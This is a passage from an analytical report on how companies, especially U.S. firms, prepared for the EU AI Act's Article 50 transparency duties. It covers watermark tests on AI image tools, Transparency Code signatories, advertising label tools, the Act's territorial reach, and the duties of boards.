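About 24 per cent of the non-EU group, or 23 companies, came from the UK, Switzerland, Norway and other European countries outside the EU. Hajdari writes that Asian firms have a "citation rate" of roughly 28 per cent, but this must be their share of the non-EU group, about 27 companies. If 28 per cent of the 1,279 Asian companies in the dataset had cited the Act, that would be 358 firms, more than the worldwide total.

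Hajdari's article also describes the non-EU companies as having no legal obligation to follow the Act. However, the Act can bind companies based outside the EU if they sell AI systems there or if people there use their systems' output. Some of the 34 U.S. companies may therefore cite the Act because they must obey it.

Thomson Reuters also reports that 38 per cent of U.S. companies had published an AI policy, based on an analysis of 1,000 companies in the same initiative. That is much higher than the share citing a framework, because a company can write its own policy without tying it to an outside standard. Many of these policies concern fairness, security or staff use of chatbots, so they do not show whether a company had prepared for the EU AI Act.

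### What published documents can show about readiness

A company that publicly names the AI Act as its framework may or may not follow it. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in the Brussels Times, argues that the Act's real test is whether people can understand when companies use AI and challenge harmful results. Mentions of the Act in company policies do not show whether people can do either.

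When a company's documents don't mention a practice, that is also weak evidence that the company lacks it. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found a formal register of AI models at only 2.7 per cent of companies, about 80 firms, while Vision Compliance reported that 17 per cent of its clients had an AI inventory. A model register is narrower than an inventory, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Vision Compliance could ask its clients, while the Foundation relied largely on public documents. Companies have little reason to publish an inventory, and doing so could help attackers or competitors, so the true share with a register is at least 2.7 per cent and may be higher.

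The results also cannot be generalised to European business, much less to small firms, because researchers chose large companies in sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers, and 43 per cent of the firms are in Asia. Even among listed companies, larger ones were much more likely to have an AI strategy. The share was about 60 per cent for those worth $50 billion or more and 33 per cent for those worth less than $2 billion.

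The dataset, like Ethisphere's survey, shows that general commitments are more common than working controls. A strategy or set of guidelines appeared at 43.7 per cent of companies, but only 12.4 per cent reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. Training programmes appeared at 31 per cent, and structured training with broad coverage at 12 per cent. Article 50 does not require most of these measures, but the figures suggest how many companies had the staff and habits to deal with a new AI rule.

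### Europe's 50 largest companies

*Decoding AI Disclosure 2025*, by FTI Consulting, Trinity College Dublin and Mason Hayes & Curran, is closer to the EU market. It searched the annual, sustainability and integrated reports of the companies in the STOXX Europe 50, a share index of the largest European firms, for the terms "AI" and "artificial intelligence". It then counted how many companies reported something in each of ten categories and compared the results with the previous year's.

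| What the company reported | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI policy or principles | 19 | 28 |
| Board oversight of AI | 23 | 34 |
| AI training or industry collaboration | 26 | 38 |
| Management of AI risks | 20 | 32 |
| Figures that measure AI use or its effects | 13 | 34 |
| Audits of AI systems | 3 | 5 |

Most of the counts rose by about half in a year, although 22 of the 50 companies still mentioned no AI policy in 2025. Audits remained rare, even though they are the category most relevant to proving compliance, because they require someone to check what the systems do. The figures come from well before August 2026, and judging by the trend, more of these companies probably had policies by then.

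All 50 companies received credit for an AI strategy in both years because the researchers accepted vague statements, so a company could score without doing much. Some of the increase may also reflect pressure from investors to write about AI, with less change inside the company. The FTI Consulting, Trinity College Dublin and Mason Hayes & Curran report separates disclosure from legal compliance and gives staff training as an example. The Act imposes an AI literacy duty but does not require companies to report on it, so a company can comply without publishing anything about it.

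These are also the companies that can best afford to prepare. SAP and Siemens, two of the eleven that reported on at least nine of the ten categories, have legal departments larger than many companies in Bitkom's sample.

### A screening of 50 European AI firms

Sprinkling Act's *EU AI Act Readiness* (2026) is the only one of these studies that looked for gaps under Article 50 company by company. Between 10 and 12 April 2026, the advisory firm screened 50 European companies that make AI products for healthcare, finance, hiring, education and business software. It concluded that 22 of them (44 per cent) had transparency duties under Article 50 that they had not addressed. It also found that 96 per cent had published no position on the AI Act.

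Sprinkling Act screened the companies using websites, official filings, LinkedIn and press releases, and did not contact any of them. Websites are a poor place to check compliance with Article 50, because a chatbot's notice appears inside the chatbot, often behind a customer login, and a watermark is invisible by design. Sprinkling Act covered about 17 companies a day, which left little time to test products. A company may also have planned to add its notice in July, since the duty did not apply until August.

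The 96 per cent figure is an even weaker measure of readiness, because the Act doesn't require companies to publish a position on it. The finding that 74 per cent of the companies had high-risk systems largely reflects the choice of sectors, since the Act's high-risk categories include hiring, education, credit and medical devices. Sprinkling Act sells advice to companies preparing for the Act, although it had no commercial relationship with those it screened.

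The 44 per cent is best read as the share of companies whose public material showed no sign of preparation four months before the deadline. Some of these companies will since have added notices, and others will have found that they did not need any.

### Tests of AI tools after the deadline

Researchers can check the marking duty directly by generating an image and looking for the mark. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) asked ten widely used AI tools on 21 September 2026 for a hyperrealistic image and a video of a person walking down the street. They got 17 files, because some tools offered only images or only video. They inspected each file's metadata and ran three free detection tools, from OpenAI, Google and the group behind the C2PA format for signed records. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal.

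| Tool | Metadata | Invisible watermark | Visible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Signed | Found | Yes |
| OpenAI | Signed | Found | No |
| Runway | Signed | Found | No |
| Adobe | Signed | None found | No |
| CapCut | Signed | None found | Yes |
| Grok | Signed | None found | No |
| HappyHorse | Unsigned | None found | Yes |
| Kling AI | Unsigned | None found | Yes |
| Meta AI | Unsigned | None found | No |
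| Luma | None found | None found | Yes |

Nine of the ten tools marked their output in some way, but only Gemini, OpenAI and Runway used both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, the two layers that the Transparency Code calls for. More tools may have both, because the researchers could not have detected a watermark that only Adobe or Meta can read.

Luma's files had only a visible watermark, but the company was not necessarily in breach, because the test took place about ten weeks before the marking deadline for older systems. Nine out of ten is a good result, given that many of these providers did not yet have a duty to mark their files.

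The September result also looks like an improvement. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38 per cent and deep fake labelling in 8 per cent. The two results are not directly comparable, because the earlier study applied its own standard of adequacy and included many less popular products. Tools from small developers may still lack marks that Google or OpenAI can easily afford, and the September test does not show whether they do.

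Rijsbosch and colleagues then uploaded the files to four social networks to see whether the platforms would read the marks and add a visible label. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 files, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. In total, 36 of 59 uploads were labelled, or 61 per cent. When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of the metadata was gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's detectors read had survived. This supports the Code's requirement for two layers of marking. If the clothing retailer's agency posts a synthetic advert on a platform that strips metadata, an invisible watermark may be the only mark left.

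Article 50 does not require platforms to label other people's posts, so the platforms' labels do not measure compliance with it. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce risks to elections, public debate and public health, and lists labels as one possible measure.

The same caution applies to the study's finding that platforms had labelled only a third of the deepfakes in a sample of 500 posts. The researchers examined these posts by hand, drawing them from a larger collection on subjects such as war, floods and AI itself. Many of the people who posted the deepfakes may have been private individuals, who have no duty to label under the Act. Some posts dated from before August 2026, and the figure did not include labels added by creators. Companies could be labelling their adverts much more or much less often.

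Text is harder to test from outside, because providers may keep their text detectors closed to the public. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that Article 50 does not require providers to evaluate their marks under a shared protocol or submit them to an independent audit. A provider that has watermarked its chatbot's answers since August can publish its own test results, but customers, competitors and researchers have few ways to confirm them.

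## When do the rules bind a U.S. company, and what did U.S. brands do?

The AI Act binds a U.S. company that offers an AI system on the EU market, even if the company has no office, staff or servers in Europe. It can also bind a company that makes or uses AI only in the United States, if the output is used in the EU. By November 2026 the largest U.S. AI developers had signed the Transparency Code as providers, but no large U.S. consumer brand had signed it. Google and Meta had added AI disclosures to their advertising products by then.

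### How the Act reaches companies outside the EU

Article 2 of the Act covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market or puts it into service there. A Californian firm that sells a chatbot to Spanish shops therefore has the same duties as a Spanish firm that does so. Article 2 also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when the output of their AI system is used in the EU. This second rule could reach very far, because hardly any company with a public website can be sure that nobody in the EU sees what its AI tools produce.

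The European Commission's guidelines narrow the second rule differently for providers and deployers. If a foreign provider does not offer its system in the EU, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use of the output there should not by itself bring the provider under the Act, though national authorities can still treat the output as non-compliant. A foreign deployer has to comply if it foresees that its output will spread and be used in the EU, for example because it directs or authorises distribution there. It does not have to comply if the output reaches Europeans through channels it could not foresee and does not control.

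Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) treats these territorial limits as one of the key updates to the May draft. A U.S. company that was unsure whether the Act covered its website therefore got the Commission's detailed answer only 13 days before the duties began.

### A U.S. retailer's global website

Suppose a shoe retailer in Ohio has a website that anyone in the world can open. The site has a support chatbot. The retailer's own staff used AI to generate the site's realistic pictures of people wearing the shoes and its articles about foot health.

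| On the website | If the retailer ships to the EU | If it sells only in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot it built itself | Tell customers that they are talking to an AI; mark longer answers | Probably nothing, because European use is incidental |
| Chatbot it bought | Nothing under Article 50; the duties fall on the supplier | Nothing |
| Pictures of synthetic people | Label them | Label them, on the Commission's reading |
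| Articles on foot health | Label them, unless the exemption for reviewed text applies | Unclear |

The right-hand column means that a visitor from Lyon could see a picture that needs a label next to a chatbot that doesn't have to identify itself. This is because the Commission treats a deployer "posting deep fakes on the globally accessible internet" as foreseeing use in the EU, but sets no such rule for chatbot providers. That passage doesn't mention articles either, so the retailer would have to judge whether it foresees European readers for its articles.

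This is a broad reading of the Act. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could decide that a picture is not "used" in the EU if the site lists prices in dollars and does not deliver to Europe. Until a court rules, a cautious retailer can label the pictures or block European visitors from the pages that show them. A retailer that ships to the EU has a much weaker argument that its pictures are not used there, because it plainly expects European customers.

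### A U.S. campaign that someone reposts in Europe

Suppose the retailer makes a television advert with a synthetic marathon runner and buys airtime only on stations in Ohio. A viewer films the screen, and the clip spreads in Spain. The retailer has no duty to label the advert, because the clip reached Europe through a channel it did not foresee or control. The viewer and the social network that hosts the clip are not deployers either, because they only passed on someone else's video.

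The answer changes if the retailer also uploads the advert to a public YouTube channel, since that puts a deep fake on the open internet, or if it lets a German distributor use the advert. The Act can therefore apply to a campaign even if the media budget covers only the United States. To show that it did not foresee European viewers, the retailer could restrict the upload to the United States and keep a record of where it bought advertising.

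The Commission applies similar reasoning to judging whether content would mislead its audience. A deployer has to consider everyone it can reasonably expect to see the content, including children and elderly people, but not those who see it because a third party passed it on. A company that shows a deep fake only to subscribers or in a corporate newsletter need not assume that the whole public will see it.

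The limit for providers covers the maker of the image generator. If the maker does not offer the tool in the EU, it does not have to start marking its output just because one clip circulates in Spain.

### An advert with a synthetic celebrity

The third case is the clearest, because the Commission uses it as an example. A company outside the EU that generates a deep fake of a celebrity for an advert shown in the EU is a deployer under the Act, so it has to label the advert. The duty applies if viewers would mistake the footage for real, whether or not the company intends to deceive them. The celebrity's consent makes no difference to this duty, but it does matter under data protection law and national rules on the use of a person's image or voice, which also apply.

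Such an advert will rarely qualify for the lighter disclosure rule for creative works. The Commission's examples of content that does not qualify include a teleshopping-style video in which simulated people use a product.

If an agency makes the advert, the labelling duty again depends on who decided whether and how to use AI. A brand that left that decision to the agency is not a deployer. The agency then has to add the label if it foresees an audience in the EU, even if it is based in New York.

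A brand can become a deployer without operating the software itself. In the Commission's view, having authority over an AI system means being responsible for the decision to use it and for how it is used, even without technical control. If the Ohio retailer tells its agency to replace a filmed actor with a synthetic double of a famous runner, it has probably made that decision. If it asks for a spring advert featuring the runner and the agency chooses to generate some of the scenes, the retailer has not made the decision. Many projects will fall in between, for instance when a brand approves a storyboard that already includes the double.

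A brand that never asks how its agency works, to try to stay outside the Act, cannot check whether the agency labels the advert. On 19 August, after the deadline, Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI transparency rules* (2026) described the advertising industry as "currently grappling" with when the rules apply, what counts as a deepfake and how to label it.

### Which U.S. companies signed the Transparency Code

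The Commission's list of signatories to the Transparency Code is the most complete public record of what U.S. companies committed to. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission (2026) counted 266 on 18 November. The Code's section for providers, on marking and detection, had 103 signatures, and its section for deployers, on labels, had 219. So 56 organisations signed both sections, 47 signed only as providers and 163 only as deployers.

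Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed only as providers. The picture agency Getty Images signed both sections. Amazon, Apple, Adobe and xAI were on neither list in November. By contrast, Amazon signed the General-Purpose AI Code in full and Meta refused to sign it.

No large U.S. consumer brand had signed either section. Some European brands had, including the airline Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari and the German department store Breuninger, so the Code did attract companies outside the technology industry. U.S. brands may have chosen not to sign because their agencies count as the deployers, because they publish few deep fakes in Europe, or because they preferred to choose their own methods. Similarly, few large U.S. companies outside information technology cited the Act in their published policies.

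The 219 deployer signatures represent fewer than 219 independent companies, because some offices of the same advertising network signed separately. McCann and Universal Media each account for seven signatures, from offices in cities such as Zagreb and Ljubljana. Five of the seven McCann offices are outside the EU, in countries including Serbia and Albania. Agencies there evidently expected the Act to affect their work, and it may also affect the work of an agency in New York.

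### What a signature shows

A company that signs the Code commits to a whole section and cannot pick individual measures, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). A senior executive with authority to bind the company has to sign, and an executive of the same rank can withdraw the company later by letter. The procedure does not include a test of the company's products.

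Some organisations on the provider list may have no marking duty. Makers of AI models and firms that sell watermarking or detection technology can sign the provider section, as can companies that are still planning to launch a product in the EU. A company does not breach the Act by not signing.

In the September 2026 test of ten AI tools, companies that had signed the Code did not always mark their files more fully than companies that had not. Files from Runway, a New York company that is not on the list of signatories, carried both layers of marking that the Code requires. The researchers found only unsigned metadata in files from Meta, which had signed the Code. Meta was not necessarily late, because the marking deadline for existing systems had not yet passed.

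The big developers' signatures also do not cover visible labels. When Google or Meta uses AI to make a deep fake for its own advertising, it is a deployer and has to label the result, but neither company has committed to the Code's rules on how to do so. EMARKETER's *Meta's AI disclosure pact will reel in AI slop* wrongly listed disclosures on texts of public interest as a requirement of Meta's signature, although they belong to the section Meta did not sign. It also listed the duty to tell users they are dealing with an AI, which is in the Act but not in the Code.

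### Why Google signed, and what it objected to

Google announced its decision on 24 July in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026). It said it was signing to support the responsible use of AI in Europe, and that the Code fitted its existing work on C2PA metadata and SynthID, its own watermark. It also named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in spreading watermarking tools based on SynthID. Apple has thus worked with Google on marking without signing the Code.

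In the same post, Google complained that more regulation while the technology is still changing could work against Europe's goals of competitiveness and simplification. It warned that people would find it harder to get clear context if "overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures" flooded online content.

The worry about overlap is reasonable, and European companies at the Clifford Chance roundtable shared it. However, it hardly applies to the section that Google signed, which concerns marks viewers cannot see. Overlap is more likely where a platform adds its own notice to an advert the advertiser has already labelled.

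In its response to the March draft of the Code, Google objected in more detail, arguing that many of the measures had no basis in the Act, were disproportionate or would quickly become outdated. The response is available in the German parliament's lobby register. The table compares some of Google's requests with the final text.

| Google's request | Final Code |
|---|---|
| Require one layer of marking, not two | Two layers for images, audio, video and text in files; one for free-form text |
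| Drop the publicly readable watermark | A public "signpost" in the content is one of four ways to make detectors work together |
| Drop the free detection tool or make it voluntary | Still required, but providers may restrict detectors for free-form text to experts |
| Remove signed, downloadable detection reports | Still required when a user asks for one |
| Remove the duties to preserve existing marks and to forbid customers to delete them | Both kept; preservation applies where feasible |
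| Stop encouraging marks at the level of the model | Encouragement kept |

The argument about layers has the strongest legal basis. Article 50(2) requires only marks in "a machine-readable format", and Google concluded that a single layer is enough if it is as good as current technology allows. The drafters kept two layers in the Code because they judged that one seldom meets the Act's quality requirements. A company that agrees with Google can still use one layer, since the Code is voluntary, but it would have to defend that choice to the authorities without relying on the Code.

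Google was concerned that a public detector would let an attacker alter a file repeatedly until the detector no longer finds the mark. The risk is real, but without a public detector, only the provider can use the mark.

U.S. technology companies disagreed about model-level marks. Firms that build products on other companies' models had complained through their trade associations that they could not watermark text without the model maker's help. Google, which makes models, opposed even encouraging model makers to provide that help voluntarily, arguing that model-level marks were less robust and reduced output quality.

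Google had warned that without changes the Code might become "an unattractive option for signatories", but it signed a version that kept most of what it had opposed. The most likely reason is that it would otherwise have had to justify its own methods to the authorities, for products used across the EU.

Meta announced that it would sign at the end of July and explained its reasons in a post on 28 July. According to the marketing agency Relevant Audience (2026), the post introduced no new setting, disclosure field or deadline for advertisers. OpenAI's public account of its preparation was about the other code, the General-Purpose AI Code. Daws (2026) reported on 31 July, in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, that OpenAI had explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits that code.

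### What changed in Google's and Meta's advertising tools

The best-documented product changes are in advertising. On 9 July, 24 days before the deadline, Google announced an "AI label setting" that lets advertisers add a label to their adverts. It covers five products, including Google Ads and Merchant Center. Advertisers can also include a label in the advert's design themselves. Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) warns that using the setting "doesn't guarantee compliance with specific regulations" and tells advertisers to seek legal advice.

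On the same day, Sharma (2026), in *Expanding AI transparency in ads*, announced a panel called "How this ad was made", which tells people when an advertiser used generative AI to create or alter an advert. People open it from the three-dot menu or information icon on the advert. Google's advertising tools also automatically add SynthID and C2PA marks to pictures that advertisers generate with them, according to the advertising trade site PPC Land (2026).

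An advertiser that publishes a deep fake cannot rely on the panel to comply with Article 50, because viewers have to open a menu to see it. The Ohio retailer would still have to put a visible label on its advert with the synthetic runner. Google can supply the marks and the label setting, but the retailer or its agency has to decide whether the advert is a deep fake and check that the label appears.

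Websites that carry the adverts have little to do. Google told publishers on 13 July, in *AI labeling regulations* (2026), that labels might appear on adverts bought through its systems, but that its tools for selling advertising space have no labelling features.

Meta made a similar change on Facebook and Instagram. ContentGrip's *Meta adds AI ad labels as synthetic creative becomes routine* reported that the disclosure appears in the advert's information menu, so it has the same weakness as Google's panel. Meta applies it automatically when advertisers use Meta's tools to generate images, backgrounds or animation. According to Global Dating Insights, Meta looks for signals such as C2PA metadata to recognise content from other companies' tools, so it can miss a picture that has lost its metadata.

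YouTube, which Google owns, had already moved its AI labels to more prominent positions in May 2026. PPC Land reports that YouTube adds the labels automatically when it finds C2PA metadata or a SynthID watermark in a video.

Rules outside the EU were also a reason for these changes. When the label setting came out, PPC Land (2026) reported that Google's help pages cite rules in India and New York alongside those of the EU. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) notes that California's AI transparency law, SB 942, also began to apply on 2 August 2026, and that South Korea and India had introduced labelling rules earlier in the year. A large U.S. company would have needed some form of marking or labelling even if the EU had postponed Article 50.

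When several large markets require similar disclosures, one global feature is usually easier to run than a separate version for each, which may be why Google made its advert panel available worldwide. Under earlier EU digital laws, some U.S. firms changed only their European services, according to The Brussels Times. An EU-only version makes more sense for the parts of the Code that go further than other countries' rules, such as the second layer of marking.

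Advertising groups also had to adapt, and some of their work for U.S. brands will fall under the Act. In a press release of 26 August, the Japanese group Dentsu (2026) called itself the first global advertising holding company to sign the Code. It promised to work with clients to label "certain AI generated or manipulated content", and to develop workflows and staff training for this. The wording suggests that Dentsu still had much of its preparation to do more than three weeks after the duty began.

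### A scorecard of 16 U.S. brands

On 11 August, the public relations news site Everything-PR published *EU AI Act Compliance* (Torossian, 2026), which rated 16 companies. Torossian called it the first comprehensive compliance scorecard for major U.S. brands. He concluded that technology companies that had signed the EU AI Pact, an earlier set of voluntary pledges, were "largely compliant", that consumer and media brands were "scrambling", and that finance was ahead of retail.

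The ratings are weak evidence because they rest on company policies, other public documents and participation in the Pact. Policies and pledges don't show whether a company actually tells users that its chatbot is an AI or labels its adverts. A careful review would also have established which brands were deployers.

The article also misdescribes the law against which it rates the companies:

- It opens with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover for breaking the disclosure rules. That is the maximum for prohibited practices. The maximum for breaches of Article 50 is €15 million or 3 per cent, as the article itself states further down.
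- It describes a duty from 2 December to put visible labels on all AI-generated content. The December date concerns machine-readable marks from older systems, and visible labels are mandatory only for deep fakes and some texts.
- It dates the high-risk rules to August 2027, which was the date for AI in regulated products before the Omnibus.

The first error more than doubles the maximum fine. The article warns that a company like Apple or Amazon could be fined more than $25 billion, which is 7 per cent of its turnover. At 3 per cent, the maximum would be about $11 billion.

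Everything-PR also recommends publishing compliance documents for commercial benefit, because AI search tools can find and cite them. That gives a company a reason to write more documents whether or not it has changed anything.

### The dispute between Washington and Brussels

The U.S. government has objected to EU digital rules mainly on the grounds that they hold back innovation and single out American companies. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In August 2025 President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminate against American technology. The Commission replied that the EU and its member states have a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their territory.

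Much of this dispute concerns laws other than the AI Act. In an opinion article, The Brussels Times traces the backlash partly to the Digital Services Act, whose content moderation rules many Americans saw as an attack on free speech. It also notes that the White House has presented AI regulation as a threat to U.S. technological leadership, an objection that does apply to the AI Act.

It is hard to argue that Article 50 discriminates against U.S. companies, because a French developer has to mark its output just as an American one does. German and French companies have also complained about the Act's timing and cost in much the same terms as Google. The argument is stronger for the general-purpose AI rules. They also apply regardless of nationality, but their strictest duties fall on the makers of the most powerful models, many of whom are American.

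A better objection is that the rules reach too far beyond the EU. The Commission defends its right to regulate what happens in the EU, but its guidelines also cover a deep fake on the website of an Ohio retailer with no European customers, because Europeans can open the page. If every jurisdiction took that view, a small company would have to follow the labelling rules of every country with internet access. But a rule limited to companies based in the EU would be easy to avoid, because an agency could publish the same advert from New York. A test based on whether the company aims its content at Europeans would address both problems better than one based on whether they can see it.

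The United States has meanwhile relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House on a four-point safety plan that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the U.S. approach as self-regulation, and Euronews contrasted it with the EU's in the headline *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

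The White House plan is closer in subject to the EU's rules on models with systemic risk than to Article 50. A developer that signed it still has to meet the Act's requirements for the models and systems it offers in Europe, but an audit done for the plan could also produce evidence that the developer can show to the AI Office.

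## Does responsibility for AI lie with the board?

The AI Act places duties on the company as provider or deployer, not on its directors, and the company decides who carries out those duties. Directors can still be responsible for AI under general company law and, in banking and some other sectors, under laws that name the board. Shareholders can vote against directors who oversee AI badly, though directors rarely lose their seats this way. Most of Europe's largest companies now report that their boards oversee AI, but there is little evidence that this improves compliance.

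### What the AI Act leaves to the company

Passador (2025), in *The EU AI Act's Silent Impact on Corporate Roles*, argues that the Act treats a company as a single actor, although lawyers, compliance officers and directors share the work and may disagree about it. The clothing retailer, for example, must label its AI-written article on children's clothes unless someone has properly reviewed it. The Act does not specify whether the marketing manager, the legal department or the chief executive should make sure of this. If the article is neither labelled nor properly reviewed, the retailer is in breach and must pay any fine.

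The Act comes closest to naming management in its postponed rules for providers of high-risk systems. These providers will need a quality management system that includes written responsibilities for management and other staff, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*, though the company still chooses who does what. Banks and other financial institutions can meet most of Article 17 by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

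The AI literacy duty does not require a particular structure either. According to Travers Smith's *The EU AI Act's AI literacy requirement*, the Commission has confirmed that a company does not have to appoint an AI officer or create an AI governance board to meet it.

Only the General-Purpose AI Code describes how to divide responsibility inside a company, and it does so only for makers of models with systemic risk. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out an arrangement that counts as sufficient:

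- a committee of the directors who supervise the executives, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk
- the executives in charge of research or products manage the risks that their work creates
- an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors how they do it
- an internal auditor or similar person reports to the supervisors on whether the measures are adequate.

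Companies can choose another arrangement if it suits them better. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

### Directors' duties in the Netherlands

Company law applies to directors even where the AI Act does not. Under Article 2:9 of the Dutch Civil Code, each director must perform their duties to the company properly, and all directors share responsibility for the general course of its affairs. A director is liable for mismanagement unless they were not seriously to blame, given the tasks assigned to others, and did what they could to limit the consequences. Many larger Dutch companies also have a supervisory board, which must oversee the management board's policy.

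If the clothing retailer were Dutch and an authority fined it for publishing deep fakes without labels, it could try to recover the money from its directors. The claim would probably fail if the board had made the marketing director responsible for labels and had followed up on reports of problems. It would have a better chance if the board had done nothing after several warnings from the company's lawyers. Usually only the company itself, or its trustee in bankruptcy, can bring such a claim, so a board that stays in office seldom faces one.

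*AI on the board agenda*, by the Dutch law firm Houthoff, advises that directors and supervisory board members often need at least a basic understanding of AI to ask the right questions. It also reports that the Dutch Data Protection Authority wants companies to set the agenda, budget and responsibilities for AI literacy at management level. The regulator's guidance does not place an additional legal duty on directors.

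### Directors' duties in Delaware

Many large U.S. companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Under the Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports important risks to the board, and they must not consciously ignore its warnings. Delaware companies can exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains that directors may still be liable for failures of oversight. To win such a case, shareholders must prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

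Two cases against Boeing's directors show how much a reporting system can matter. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders proceed with a claim over the two 737 MAX crashes because they had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle. After the crashes the board set up an aerospace safety committee, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). Shareholders sued again after a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in flight in January 2024, but the court dismissed that claim on 13 August 2026. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after a widely reported event.

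Few claims against directors for failed oversight reach trial. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, but the parties settled on the second day. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, it was perhaps the first such trial involving a director of a public company. A trial of directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, over their oversight of food safety, ended in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described the directors as very likely to win, even though testimony had raised doubts about whether the company had a proper reporting system.

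Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) pointed out in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that, as of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim about AI oversight. If the Ohio shoe retailer were a Delaware company and received a European fine for unlabelled pictures, its shareholders would have a weak case against the directors. They would have to show that the directors had made no real attempt to monitor an important risk, or had knowingly let the breach continue. Labels on adverts are also far less central to a shoe retailer than safety is to an aircraft maker. A company whose main product is an AI system would face a more serious claim.

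### Sector laws that name the board

Other EU laws put duties directly on boards. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, makes the board ultimately responsible for the firm's IT risks. The board must approve the firm's digital resilience strategy, including how much risk it will tolerate, and its members must train regularly to keep their knowledge up to date. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires boards in sectors such as energy, transport and health to approve and oversee security measures.

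*The Current State of Board AI Policies and Oversight in Europe* (Çelikmen, 2025) notes that DORA covers the AI systems that financial firms use. However, DORA is about resilience, so it makes a bank's board responsible if hackers take over the bank's chatbot or the chatbot's supplier fails. It does not deal with whether the chatbot tells customers that it is an AI, so a bank's board has no more specific duty under Article 50 than the retailer's board has.

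### Shareholder votes

Investors often rely on proxy advisers, firms that research companies and recommend how to vote at shareholder meetings. Glass Lewis, one of the two largest, has published a policy on AI for continental Europe in its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*. Glass Lewis asks every company that develops or uses AI to disclose the board's role in overseeing AI and how directors stay informed. Boards may close gaps in their knowledge through training or by appointing directors with AI expertise. Glass Lewis does not prefer a particular structure, so the whole board, a committee or specific directors can take on the oversight.

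Glass Lewis will generally not oppose a company's directors for ignoring this request. It considers opposing them only when poor oversight or management of AI has caused material harm to shareholders and it finds the board's oversight, response or disclosure insufficient. A missing label on the retailer's website would be very unlikely to meet these conditions. Glass Lewis's U.S. policy has a similar condition, according to Weil's *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026).

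Even directors who lose a vote rarely leave the board. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 U.S. nominees tracked by Glass Lewis failed to win majority support, for any reason, in the first half of 2026, and only four of them left their boards. At large European companies, no nominee lost an uncontested election.

Glass Lewis's benchmark voting policy is about to lose much of its influence. From 2027 the firm will replace its single recommendation with several, based for example on management's perspective or a sustainability perspective, according to The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025). In *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy*, Fox, Gerber and colleagues expect votes to become harder to predict.

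Investors seem to want boards to be accountable for AI. In Glass Lewis's 2024 survey, most European companies that responded thought it was too early to hold any board accountable for AI, but nearly nine in ten European investors disagreed. Most investors did not expect every board to have an AI specialist. According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, shareholder proposals on AI have received average support of about 30 per cent, which is too little to pass but enough for a board to notice.

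### What the guidance asks of boards

Other advice to boards has less authority and often comes from people who sell related services. After the Omnibus, the U.S. National Association of Corporate Directors published *EU AI Act Deadlines Moved, but Board Duties Didn't* by Bernhardt, who runs a firm that advises boards on AI. In *AI as a board-level imperative* (2026), the law firm Freshfields offers to help boards put its advice into practice. In *Digital Governance After the AI Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Kostakis Bouzoukas, the founder of a platform on AI governance, describes the minimum a listed company's board should set up.

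| Guidance | What it asks for | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| General-Purpose AI Code | A board committee or independent body that oversees systemic risk; assurance from auditors | Voluntary, but helps signatories show compliance |
| Dutch Data Protection Authority | An agenda, budget and responsibilities for AI literacy at management level | Regulator's guidance |
| Glass Lewis | Disclosure of the board's role; directors who understand AI | Voting advice to investors |
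| Bernhardt | A named owner for each consequential AI system; a record of approvals | None |
| Bouzoukas | A responsible committee; one accountable executive; regular figures; rules on which incidents reach the board | None |
| Freshfields | Boards that can explain how the company governs AI, what risks it has found and how it responds | None |

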